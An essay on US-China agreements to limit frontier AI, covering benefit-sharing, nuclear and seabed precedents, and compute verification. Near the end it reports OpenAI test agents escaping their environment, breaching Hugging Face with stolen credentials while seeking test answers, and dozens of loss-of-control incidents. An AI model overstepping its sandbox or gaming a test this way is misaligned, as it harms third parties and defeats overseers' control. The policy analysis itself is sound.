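The game in the previous section shows how large a payment would have to be. When the extra gain from racing, g, is 5, a state scores 12 by racing alone and 10 if both hold back, so it would race even against a rival it fully trusted. Now suppose that each state also receives a benefit, s, as long as both hold back. Joint restraint is then worth 10 + s and the other scores stay the same. A state should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is at least

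(3 + g)/(6 + s).

With g at 5, this threshold is 8/(6 + s). It equals 1 when s is 2, so no amount of trust can produce restraint unless the benefit exceeds 2. When s is 4, the threshold is 0.8. The benefit can be smaller than the gain from racing because it only has to outweigh the two points by which racing alone beats joint restraint.

This assumes that the benefit stops as soon as either state races. A state that cheats in secret would continue to receive it, so the benefit alone would not make honesty the better choice. It would still reduce the amount of verification an agreement needs, because a state caught cheating loses the benefit as well as the head start. At this level of g, an agreement needs a 50 per cent chance of timely discovery without the benefit, and 25 per cent with an s of 4.

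It is less clear who would pay. If two equal rivals each pay the other 4, the payments cancel out. If only one pays, its score for joint restraint falls from 10 to 6, half of what it could get by racing alone.

A transfer between rivals with unequal gains from racing can make joint restraint better for both. Suppose one state would gain nothing extra from racing, while the other would gain 5 points. The first prefers joint restraint to racing alone by 3 points, and the second prefers racing alone by 2. If the first transfers 2.5 points to the second, both prefer joint restraint. But if the two states' extra gains from racing add up to more than 6 points, no transfer between them can make both prefer restraint.

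*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and notes that each side's incentives to sign may depend heavily on this gap. If the leader has more to gain from racing, China would have to compensate the United States for restraint, which is the reverse of what most advocates of benefit-sharing have in mind.

Both rivals can gain only if the benefit comes from something that restraint leaves intact. They could keep selling the systems the agreement permits, cooperate on medical AI, and relax trade barriers. When the United States blocks a chip sale to China, the American seller loses revenue and the Chinese buyer goes without the chip, so both countries would gain something if the sale were allowed.

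However, a state also needs chips to race. Suppose a benefit of 4 consists of chips that raise the recipient's gain from racing from 5 to 7. The threshold is then 10/10, so even complete trust leaves the recipient indifferent between racing and holding back. Aarne and Petrie compare agreements by how much each would improve the first defector's chance of winning, and the same test can be applied to benefits. A cancer drug would pass it, but a data centre full of unrestricted chips would not. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing AI technology leads a trailing state to join a race it would otherwise have avoided, because catching up now seems possible.

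The United States and China could instead pay third countries to stay out of the race. These payments would reduce the risk that others build what the two rivals have agreed not to build, but they would not change the incentives between the two.

### Nuclear help for renouncing weapons

The usual precedent for benefit-sharing is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology, and states that could help them with it committed to doing so. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

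The technical help was modest. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, also provides equipment and training to about 150 countries, much of it for cancer treatment, farming and water management. In the early 2020s, its main fund for this work received around 90 million euros a year in voluntary contributions, or about 600,000 euros per country. Countries that wanted nuclear power stations generally had to buy them, and only about thirty have any. The United States and Russia cut their arsenals deeply after the Cold War, but none of the five recognised nuclear powers disarmed. According to Dennis and colleagues, the resulting inequality has become more contentious over time.

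Nearly every state has still joined the treaty. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, conclude that agreements use benefit-sharing to encourage participation. They cite the IAEA and the agency that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, which similarly supports the peaceful use of chemistry. But this does not show that states joined because of the help. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had little prospect of building a bomb and gained from an agreement that stopped their neighbours from building one. West Germany and Japan could have built one, but they had American military protection, which was probably worth far more to them than technical assistance. *Sharing the AI Windfall* counts such protection among the benefits the United States could offer in an AI agreement.

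Help given for peaceful purposes also ended up in weapons programmes. India, which never joined the treaty, carried out its first nuclear test in 1974 with plutonium made in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The countries that exported nuclear technology responded by tightening their controls. Iran joined the treaty, which entitled it to civilian technology, but it ran a secret nuclear programme until an opposition group exposed it in 2002.

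The nuclear precedent is weakest as a guide to relations between the main rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they provided its benefits rather than receiving them. They limited their own arsenals in separate agreements, under which neither compensated the other. The treaty is therefore good evidence that two enemies can cooperate to keep a dangerous technology from spreading, but it provides little evidence on whether either could secure the other's restraint by offering benefits.

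### The seabed regime

The rules for mining the deep seabed are a better test of whether governments can make companies share. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which governments adopted in the same year as the Palme report, declared the minerals under international waters the common heritage of mankind and created the International Seabed Authority to manage them. A company that wanted to mine had to propose two sites of similar value. The Authority would reserve one of them for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own mining company. The company also had to offer its technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not obtain it on the open market.

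The Reagan administration refused to sign, partly because it objected to the compulsory transfer of technology and the limits on production. Most other industrial countries held off ratifying. In 1994 governments revised the terms. They dropped the compulsory transfer and the production limits, had the Enterprise start through joint ventures, and guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined, but they kept the reserved sites. Most industrial countries then joined. The Clinton administration signed the revised terms, but the Senate has never approved them.

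By August 2026 the Authority had 171 member states and the European Union as members, but had not authorised any mining. According to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026), the Enterprise was "still in development" and governments were still negotiating how to share the proceeds. So 44 years after the original bargain, there was no mining income to share. The sharing terms are only partly to blame, since mining at such depths is difficult and for most of that time was not clearly profitable.

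The American refusal began to matter more in April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to help companies mine the seabed under domestic law, including in international waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, then applied for American permits through an American subsidiary. Two of its other subsidiaries already held exploration contracts from the Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. These contracts cover sites that earlier applicants had given up for the benefit of developing countries. The American applications cover many of the same areas, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026), and rest on a 1980 law whose standing under international law is disputed.

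The Authority opened an inquiry in July 2025 into whether the company was still keeping to its contracts. In June 2026 the two subsidiaries took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, arguing that the inquiry was unfair. The tribunal's seabed chamber issued provisional orders on 18 July but did not decide the main dispute (EJIL: Talk!, *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*, 2026).

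In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration certified the company's exploration application, a step towards a licence. Conservation groups sued on 30 September, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December on both the exploration licence and the commercial mining permit (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)).

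Industrial countries accepted the reserved sites but not the compulsory transfer of technology, which suggests that an AI agreement would be more likely to succeed if companies were asked for money or access rather than their training methods. The dispute since 2025 shows how one powerful country outside an agreement can give a company a way around it. An AI company facing a costly duty to share would have a similar reason to look for a friendlier government.

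The seabed bargain is a limited comparison because it was about fairness. Nobody expected a mining race to destroy the countries taking part, so the United States could reject the bargain without becoming less safe. A government that left an AI agreement would have to consider the danger of a renewed race.

A country that leaves a benefit-sharing agreement may still have a duty to prevent harm. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary international law obliges the United States to prevent pollution from seabed mining, even though it rejected the rules on sharing the benefits. If this is right, there is a case for keeping safety duties legally separate from benefit-sharing, so that a dispute over money does not end both. But paying countries for restraint only works if their benefits depend on meeting those duties.

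### Can sharing avoid spreading the danger?

The most direct objection to benefit-sharing is that it could spread the capabilities an agreement is meant to contain. More people would be able to misuse powerful systems, and more developers might compete to build the most advanced ones. Dennis and colleagues accept that these harms could outweigh the benefits in some cases.

Defenders reply that the parties can choose what to share. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests sharing specialised systems, such as ones for healthcare, or general systems one to three generations old, with monitoring and a way to withdraw access. Sharing some technology with a rival also makes the giver safer. The United States shares data with China on objects in orbit, because a satellite collision could harm both countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that every country has a similar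 reason to spread methods for keeping AI under control. It compares this with the Cold War, when the United States shared information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

The reply works well for locks and satellite data, which would hardly help a rival win a war. Whether it works for AI is less clear, because a method that makes a system follow instructions reliably can also make that system more useful to an army. Restrictions also make a benefit less valuable. A system that is old, specialised and easy to switch off is safe to share largely because it would not help anyone win a race, so a state tempted to race may not accept it as compensation.

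### Would the payer keep its promise?

A state that gives up its own AI programme for a share of future benefits has to trust the state that keeps one. If that state later gains a decisive military advantage, it no longer needs the other's cooperation and has no material reason to keep sharing the benefits. *Sharing the AI Windfall* acknowledges this problem and suggests oversight by an international body, formal treaties and valuable assets held in escrow, but accepts that all of these may fail to bind a country that can break its commitments with almost no consequences.

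Countries that promised benefits in return for restraint have broken their promises with much less power than that. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions. According to Wasil and colleagues, Iran kept complying at first, as IAEA inspectors confirmed, then reduced its compliance as the sanctions intensified. A government deciding whether to give up frontier AI in exchange for American benefits would remember this.

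One remedy is for each side to take small, reversible steps and receive something for each step before taking the next. In an example from *Sharing the AI Windfall*, China halts its most advanced projects without dismantling them, so that it can restart if the United States stops paying. This protects the recipient but also lets it resume racing quickly, so the payer needs good verification.

The difficulty is greatest when the payment is meant to let one side win. *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers paying rivals to accept an American lead, so that American developers have time to work on safety. The essay warns that China might prefer to attack American data centres if it expected the United States to break the deal once it was far enough ahead. It therefore suggests that the United States may have to share power as well as benefits, for instance by giving China some control over the most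 advanced systems. A laboratory owned by both countries could pay benefits to each directly. Under a common security agreement neither side moves decisively ahead, so each still needs the other's restraint and, while that restraint lasts, has a reason to keep paying for it.

### Whose benefits are they to share?

The benefits governments would be promising belong mostly to companies, whose directors owe duties to their shareholders. Dennis and colleagues note that a large voluntary donation could conflict with those duties. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit organisation, an arrangement similar to a windfall clause. It dropped the cap in 2025 to attract investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but that status does not oblige it to give away profits above any level.

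This is a strong objection to relying on generosity, but governments have other ways to obtain what they promise. They can tax AI companies, buy access from them at the market price, or make sharing a condition of an export licence. Companies may welcome a subsidy that brings them customers. The US Export-Import Bank already helps foreign buyers pay for American AI, though it authorised less than 8 million dollars for this between January 2020 and September 2023. In each case the company keeps its property, but taxpayers and legislators then have to settle the dispute, and the funding depends on each new budget.

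### Rivals and bystanders

Benefit-sharing may appeal most to the countries whose restraint matters least. A system two generations behind the American frontier could be valuable to a hospital in Kenya but would be worth little to China, whose own models are more advanced. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic excluded China from their services in January 2025, and Chinese companies built competing systems anyway. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the United States and China as the primary parties because no agreement would work without them.

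Sharing AI's benefits with other countries can become part of the rivalry between the United States and China. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) compare it to foreign aid that countries use to compete for influence, with poorer countries having to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. The United States has pledged 100 million dollars through one partnership for AI access and training in developing countries, and China promises to support AI infrastructure there. Wiaterek and Snoeij also note that past benefit-sharing schemes, such as those in global health, have rarely reduced inequalities of power.

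The reply is that an agreement between two countries would not last long if a third could undermine it. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a wider coalition, so that each could be confident that nobody else was building a superintelligence. They would need countries such as Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply chips or the machines that make them and could help enforce an agreement or let others evade it. Paying such countries makes sense once the United States and China have decided to hold back.

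To bring China into an agreement, the United States would have to offer something China wants and lacks, most obviously advanced chips. China would also need these chips to overtake the United States if the agreement failed, so the offer would depend on whether anyone could tell how China was using them.

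## Why civilian use makes an agreement hard to check

An inspector could count the advanced chips in a Chinese data centre without learning much else. To find out whether the chips were training a banned system or handling a bank's customer service, the inspector would have to look at the programs they ran and the data they exchanged. This information might also reveal how a company trains its best models, or what the army was doing in the same building.

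### Transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, can't fully explain why rivals rarely limit their arms. A state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in, and with enough access they would notice cheating almost at once. States often refuse because inspectors would learn other things too. Someone who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

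In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm and another monitors it. Inspectors need enough access to have a good chance of noticing cheating, or they won't deter it. But if they learn too much, the monitoring state would do better to exploit the information, by attacking or building up its own forces, than to keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more access than the monitored state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even though one would have left both states better off.

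Larger gains from AI raise the minimum chance of timely discovery needed for an agreement. In the earlier game, raising the gain from racing from 5 to 6 raises this minimum from 50 to 75 per cent. If a state can safely allow only enough access for a 60 per cent chance of discovery, an agreement is possible at a gain of 5 but not at 6.

Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed no militarily useful information, states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could allow as much inspection as the agreement needed. This result assumes, as the Palme Commission did, that arming only uses up wealth, which may not be true of AI.

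The trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets is milder for some agreements than for others. Producing the material for nuclear bombs takes a few large plants that work slowly, so inspectors can watch them without going near much else. Turning the material into bombs is quick, small-scale work that could happen on many military bases, so inspectors checking a ban on it would have to visit them. Inspections are also safer for an open society where civilian firms own the relevant sites than for a closed one where the army owns them. On this reasoning, opening data centres to inspectors might expose fewer military secrets in the United States than in China. But American companies are ahead and have more trade secrets to lose.

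Iraq shows how badly the trade-off can turn out. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, and this contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed weaknesses in its forces, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The great powers did limit battleships, which their spies could monitor without inspections.

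A government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can always blame the inspections, so its stated objections are imperfect evidence. Iraq's case is more persuasive because Iraq had no weapons to hide and suffered severely for its refusal.

### Distinguishability and integration

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so calling a technology dual-use explains little about whether states can limit it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) replaces the label with two measurements.

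Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. When it is low, inspectors have to see more. A warship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, but a fermenter that makes vaccines could also make biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by four things: the technology's physical features, how far military and civilian development follow different paths, whether armed forces deploy it in recognisable ways, and how quickly a civilian version could become a military one.

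Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to be high when the technology has many uses and each additional use costs little. When integration is high, inspections do more damage because they reveal more military and commercial secrets. An inspector at a nuclear reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector checking that a civilian factory makes no armed drones might learn how many drones of any kind the country could build in a war, and perhaps how the company makes its batteries.

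Together, the two measurements give four combinations:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects, with few obstacles to checking. Example: long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements are possible if states limit inspections or do without them. Example: warships |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Agreements are possible if states accept intrusive inspections. Example: nuclear technology | The "dead zone", where inspectors need to see a great deal and states can't afford to show it. Example: cyber weapons |

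To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed every technology that states have used as a distinct weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. They found 24 and checked them against the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. Some technologies changed category over time, so the study has 29 episodes. For each episode, they asked whether states reached an agreement, how they monitored it, and what negotiators said about the obstacles.

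Only two episodes combine high distinguishability with low integration, and both produced agreements. Sixteen involve technologies that are easy to distinguish but widely used. States limited many of these technologies by relying on their own intelligence gathering or by restricting where and when inspectors could go. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, for example, limited the great powers' warships without any inspections.

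Of the six episodes involving technologies that have few uses but whose military and civilian forms are hard to tell apart, those over nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons led to agreements. During the nuclear talks in 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal trade secrets about Western reactor technology. They did not raise any wider danger to their armed forces, and they saw that inspections would also show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. Chemical companies also worried about trade secrets and pressed for limits on inspections of their plants.

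The remaining five episodes are in the dead zone: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement among these five is the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no standing verification system.

### Missiles and anti-satellite weapons

The most convincing evidence comes from two technologies that changed category while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating about them. In 1964, the two governments discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused.

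By the early 1970s, military missiles and space launchers had become quite different. Armies kept missiles in hardened underground silos, whereas space launchers were larger, ran on liquid fuel and took off from well-known sites. American intelligence analysts could easily tell them apart in a 1971 estimate, which Vaynman and Volpe attribute more to changes in the rockets than to better spy satellites. The United States stopped demanding inspections and agreed with the Soviet Union to limit missiles in the talks known as SALT.

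Arms control in space became harder as satellites gained more uses. Early satellites had few uses and the military ones were recognisable, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s, spacecraft could manoeuvre up to a satellite and dock with it to repair or sabotage it. Armed forces and businesses had also come to depend on satellites for many purposes. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it wasn't one. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information about space systems.

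Bad relations between the superpowers do not explain this contrast. They signed a second SALT treaty in 1979 while the anti-satellite talks were stalling, and in 1987 they agreed to detailed inspections of shorter-range missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Other differences may have mattered, however, such as the Reagan administration's plans for missile defences in space, which a ban on anti-satellite weapons could have hindered.

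### Does AI belong in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They argue that a military AI system will look much like a civilian one, with any sign of its purpose hidden in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. But states will use AI in so many weapons and products that they will refuse to give a rival that access. They suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities. Their chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) again places AI in the dead zone.

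This conclusion goes beyond their data, because AI is not one of the 24 technologies. They left out any technology that only forms part of a weapon, improves or supports one, or helps to manufacture it, and much of AI's military value is of this kind. They point out that including such technologies would have made their theory look stronger, since most are widely used, their military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, and no agreement limits them. But including them would have been misleading, because states had little to gain from limiting them. The data therefore contain no supporting technology that rivals had strong reasons to limit together. Frontier AI would be such a technology if it threatened both rivals.

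Five episodes are also limited evidence that a problem is insurmountable. Vaynman and Volpe say that technology is only one influence on arms control, and they set aside others, such as domestic politics and the balance of power.

The history of missiles shows that military uses of a technology can become easier to recognise, and in their 2025 chapter Vaynman and Volpe propose a way to achieve this for AI. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that made military systems recognisable. But missiles became recognisable because of silos and heavy launchers, which were useful in their own right. A watermark has no such use, so a state that wanted to disguise a military system would have little reason to apply it honestly.

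An agreement could also avoid the theory's distinction between military and civilian uses by limiting very large training runs, whether a company or an army carries them out. Inspectors would then only have to tell a forbidden training run from other computing, but they would still have to look inside data centres that hold many other people's secrets.

### Checking computing power

The main reply to Vaynman and Volpe is that inspectors can check hardware instead of software. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that AI depends on data, algorithms and computing power, and that only computing power is a physical asset. Hickey (2024) reaches a similar view in *The GPT Dilemma* by applying Vaynman and Volpe's framework to each stage of a model's development. A model built to help doctors could be adapted for battlefield triage, and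 computers meant for climate research could help plan a war, but computing power is still the most promising input for telling civilian from military use.

Large training runs are rare enough to monitor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on activities that occupy thousands of advanced chips for several months, which excludes most computing by universities and ordinary businesses.

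*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could check a limit on training. They would first locate the chips, by tracking them from the factories or visiting data centres, and use cameras to check that none left. They would then rule out sites that could not contribute to a large training run. At the remaining sites, operators would declare what their chips had done, and inspectors would confirm enough of it to show that the unconfirmed chip time was too short for a violation.

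A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm declared work that took 7 million, 200,000 remain unexplained. A forbidden run that needed 20 million chip-hours could not have happened at that site in that month, but a hundred similar sites might have completed it together in their unexplained hours. Inspectors therefore have to account for chip use across a whole country, because small gaps at many sites can add up to a forbidden run.

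To confirm the declared work, inspectors could rerun samples of it and compare the results, but they would need the developer's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data centre that both sides trust, though they call that "a tall order". They also describe a method that doesn't require seeing the code, which is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. The chips could then serve customers but couldn't efficiently train a large model together.

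Finding undeclared sites is a separate problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that outsiders could detect a hidden facility with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, but this figure comes from a single analysis. Nobody has established how small a facility must be to escape notice. AI research is even harder to detect because it needs relatively few chips, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Such research could produce better algorithms that let developers build a dangerous system with less computing power than the agreement forbids.

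A critic at the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States considers it a "category error" to count and cap AI as if it were a class of weapons. In this view, AI is a general capability, and countries compete over its inputs. But the critic's list of inputs includes computing power and chip factories, which inspectors can count.

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but would be able to after about five years of serious effort. Their estimate assumes difficult conditions, in which developers could spread training across many small sites and armies would use the same technology for secret work. They expected verification of AI inside weapons to remain limited even after five years. They therefore largely agree with Vaynman and Volpe about weapons, but disagree with them about data centres.

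### A duty to declare large training runs

Even under a modest agreement, inspectors might need to see a lot. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement that requires the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Neither country has to give up its runs, so the agreement provides warning but not restraint. Daley assumes that both countries want this warning. That is plausible if neither expects a small lead to last, but a country that expected to win outright would prefer secrecy.

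Under the agreement, national laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that would show any tampering. A secretariat run by both countries would compare these records with lists of chips and request access if the evidence suggested a violation. Such a body would be unusual. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examines a set of arms control agreements in which the parties inspected each other directly under 58 of 61 bilateral verification arrangements.

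To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, the secretariat might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. It might also need to examine the data passing between the chips and the training work itself. This information could reveal how a company organises its most valuable process, how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

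Summaries leak information too. A series of brief reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and records of chip purchases, the reports might show when its next model is due. A rival government can also keep the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

For this reason, Daley argues, better monitoring can leave less room for agreement. Suppose that, on a scale of access from 0 to 10, Coe and Vaynman's minimum (the access inspectors need) is 4 and their maximum (the access a state can safely allow) is 6. Better analysis might let inspectors reach the same confidence with 3. But if it also helps them extract more secrets, so that the maximum falls to 2, agreement is no longer possible. A tool that improved detection without helping espionage would leave more room for agreement. Daley does not measure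 either effect, so it is unclear which will be larger.

Politics can make an agreement harder to check. A government that fears espionage provides less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The agreement's opponents in the rival's capital can then demand more access, which increases the fear of espionage. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and how much doubt to accept was a political question. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

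Even if inspectors could measure training perfectly, a duty to declare training runs would have gaps. Models can gain abilities without a new training run by computing for longer when they answer a question. Rivals would also need to learn of a secret run before the developer copies the finished model, because they could not stop it afterward. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that total training computation will reveal too little about covert development. If so, inspectors would need more detailed evidence, which would increase the risk of exposing secrets.

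### Checking without seeing the secrets

Daley's remedy is "filterable" monitoring, in which equipment would separate the fact that shows compliance from other information, and the inspected country could check what the inspectors had collected and kept. Arms inspectors have done something similar before. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25 but had a different arrangement of warheads. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors used a radiation detector to tell them apart with little disruption. They say AI has no comparable test for whether a system will be harmful. A test for narrower facts, such as which program a computer ran, may be easier to find.

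In principle, cryptography lets one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine, without handing over the data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports that the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic demonstrated a version of this in which each side kept some of its data private. They used confidential computing, a commercial technology that protects data while a chip processes it.

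The demonstration was small. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), it used five rows of data and GPT-2, which was already old in 2024 and much weaker than frontier models. A later pilot used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite but needed only one chip, and Google's own services certified the result. An American auditor might accept Google's certification, but the Chinese government probably would not.

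Everyone in these trials wanted them to work, but a treaty needs methods that hold up when a government tries to defeat them. Harack thinks confidential computing could already support checks on commercial models but warns that its designers did not build it to withstand the United States or China. For checks involving state secrets, Harack proposes a neutral data centre that both countries would oversee, though nobody has built one. Operators would record a digital fingerprint of each computation, which identifies the data without revealing it. Inspectors could later use the fingerprints to confirm that they had received the true data, then test it inside the neutral centre. Only their verdict would leave the building.

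Researchers have made progress on parts of the problem, though neither of the two methods described here would find a hidden data centre. Running a finished model again can produce tiny numerical differences, so it is hard to tell an innocent mismatch from a false declaration by the developer. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) removes this ambiguity by having the developer also report details such as how many requests the chips processed together. The repeated run should then match exactly, so the check gives a pass or fail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The designers have estimated the cost of a demonstration device but have not built it.

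Others are testing sensors that sit outside the chips and need no access to the software. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports early measurements of electrical current from a single Nvidia system. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, find that power readings alone place only weak limits on hidden computation, and that the limits tighten as inspectors get more access. Measuring power externally therefore does not remove the trade-off. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced what inspectors learn in six narrowly defined checks, but considers it unproven that a whole system could do the same against a hostile state.

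Governments could start some checks before all of this technology is ready. Physical inspections are possible now, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work the closest to ready, because they need little new equipment. Their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls to test methods for a later treaty, such as estimating a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a trusted server.

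All of these methods require cooperation from people who run or work in the data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* treats verification as a technical question but warns that legal and commercial obstacles may stop it before technical limits do. A government that promised a rival access to its country's largest AI data centres would usually be promising access to property it does not own.

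## What changes when companies, not states, build the technology

Governments often make promises about property they do not own. Under the ban on chemical weapons, they open private chemical plants to foreign inspectors. Private ownership doesn't make such a promise worthless, and critics who think it does for AI usually have one of four claims in mind: that companies may have less reason than states to hold back, that perhaps no state is answerable for what its companies do, that a state may be unable to make its companies obey, or that companies may have so much influence over a government that it never wants to restrain them. People often confuse these claims, but each can be true while the others are false, and the events of 2026 support some of them much better than others.

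### Company incentives

In the game used earlier, a state that gains 5 from racing and expects to lose 4 in a shared catastrophe should hold back if it sees at least a 0.67 chance that its rival will too. A company in the same position collects the gain as revenue and a higher share price, but most of the loss falls on other people. Suppose the company bears only a quarter of the loss, or 1. Racing alone then gives it 7 + 5 − 1 = 11, more than the 10 it gets from joint restraint. For holding back to make sense, the chance that its rival will do the same would have to be at least 7/6, or about 1.17. No probability can be higher than 1, so the company never holds back, however much it trusts its competitors.

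The quarter is an invented figure, but with these scores any company that bears less than half the loss will race. The real share could be much smaller, because limited liability means shareholders can lose no more than they invested. American agencies value a life at $10 million, so a disaster that killed one American in a hundred would cost about $34 trillion. Anthropic's entire first-day value of $1.75 trillion is about a twentieth of that, and if the disaster wiped it out, shareholders would lose no more money in a disaster twice as bad.

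But a company does not keep the whole gain either. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations, and that most of the rest went to customers. If the company in the game kept 60 per cent of the gain and still bore a quarter of the loss, its threshold would fall to 0.83, and it might hold back if it trusted its competitors. The people who run AI companies would also die in an extinction, but they might weigh only their own lives against their own fortunes, whereas a government is supposed to consider all its citizens.

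In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom that makes the risks worse.

When an AI company decides how carefully to run a test, the resulting harm can fall on another company, as happened in July 2026. OpenAI was giving a cybersecurity test to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction). The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to a legal complaint summarised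 in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. They reached five customer datasets, and the damage was small.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that cared only about the damage to itself might have done the same, since the breach threatened OpenAI's reputation and computers.

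When a company harms outsiders, the usual remedy is to make it pay for the harm. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had misled the public about its safety practices and that its testing was a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI had told the state about more than 80 times it lost control of agents during testing.

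California is asking for a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. But a court could count violations in other ways, and California also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change the practices and give up any profits from them. Those demands could alter OpenAI's incentives. Still, liability works best for small and medium-sized disasters, because no lawsuit can recover more than a company has.

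### Anthropic's listing and its training delay

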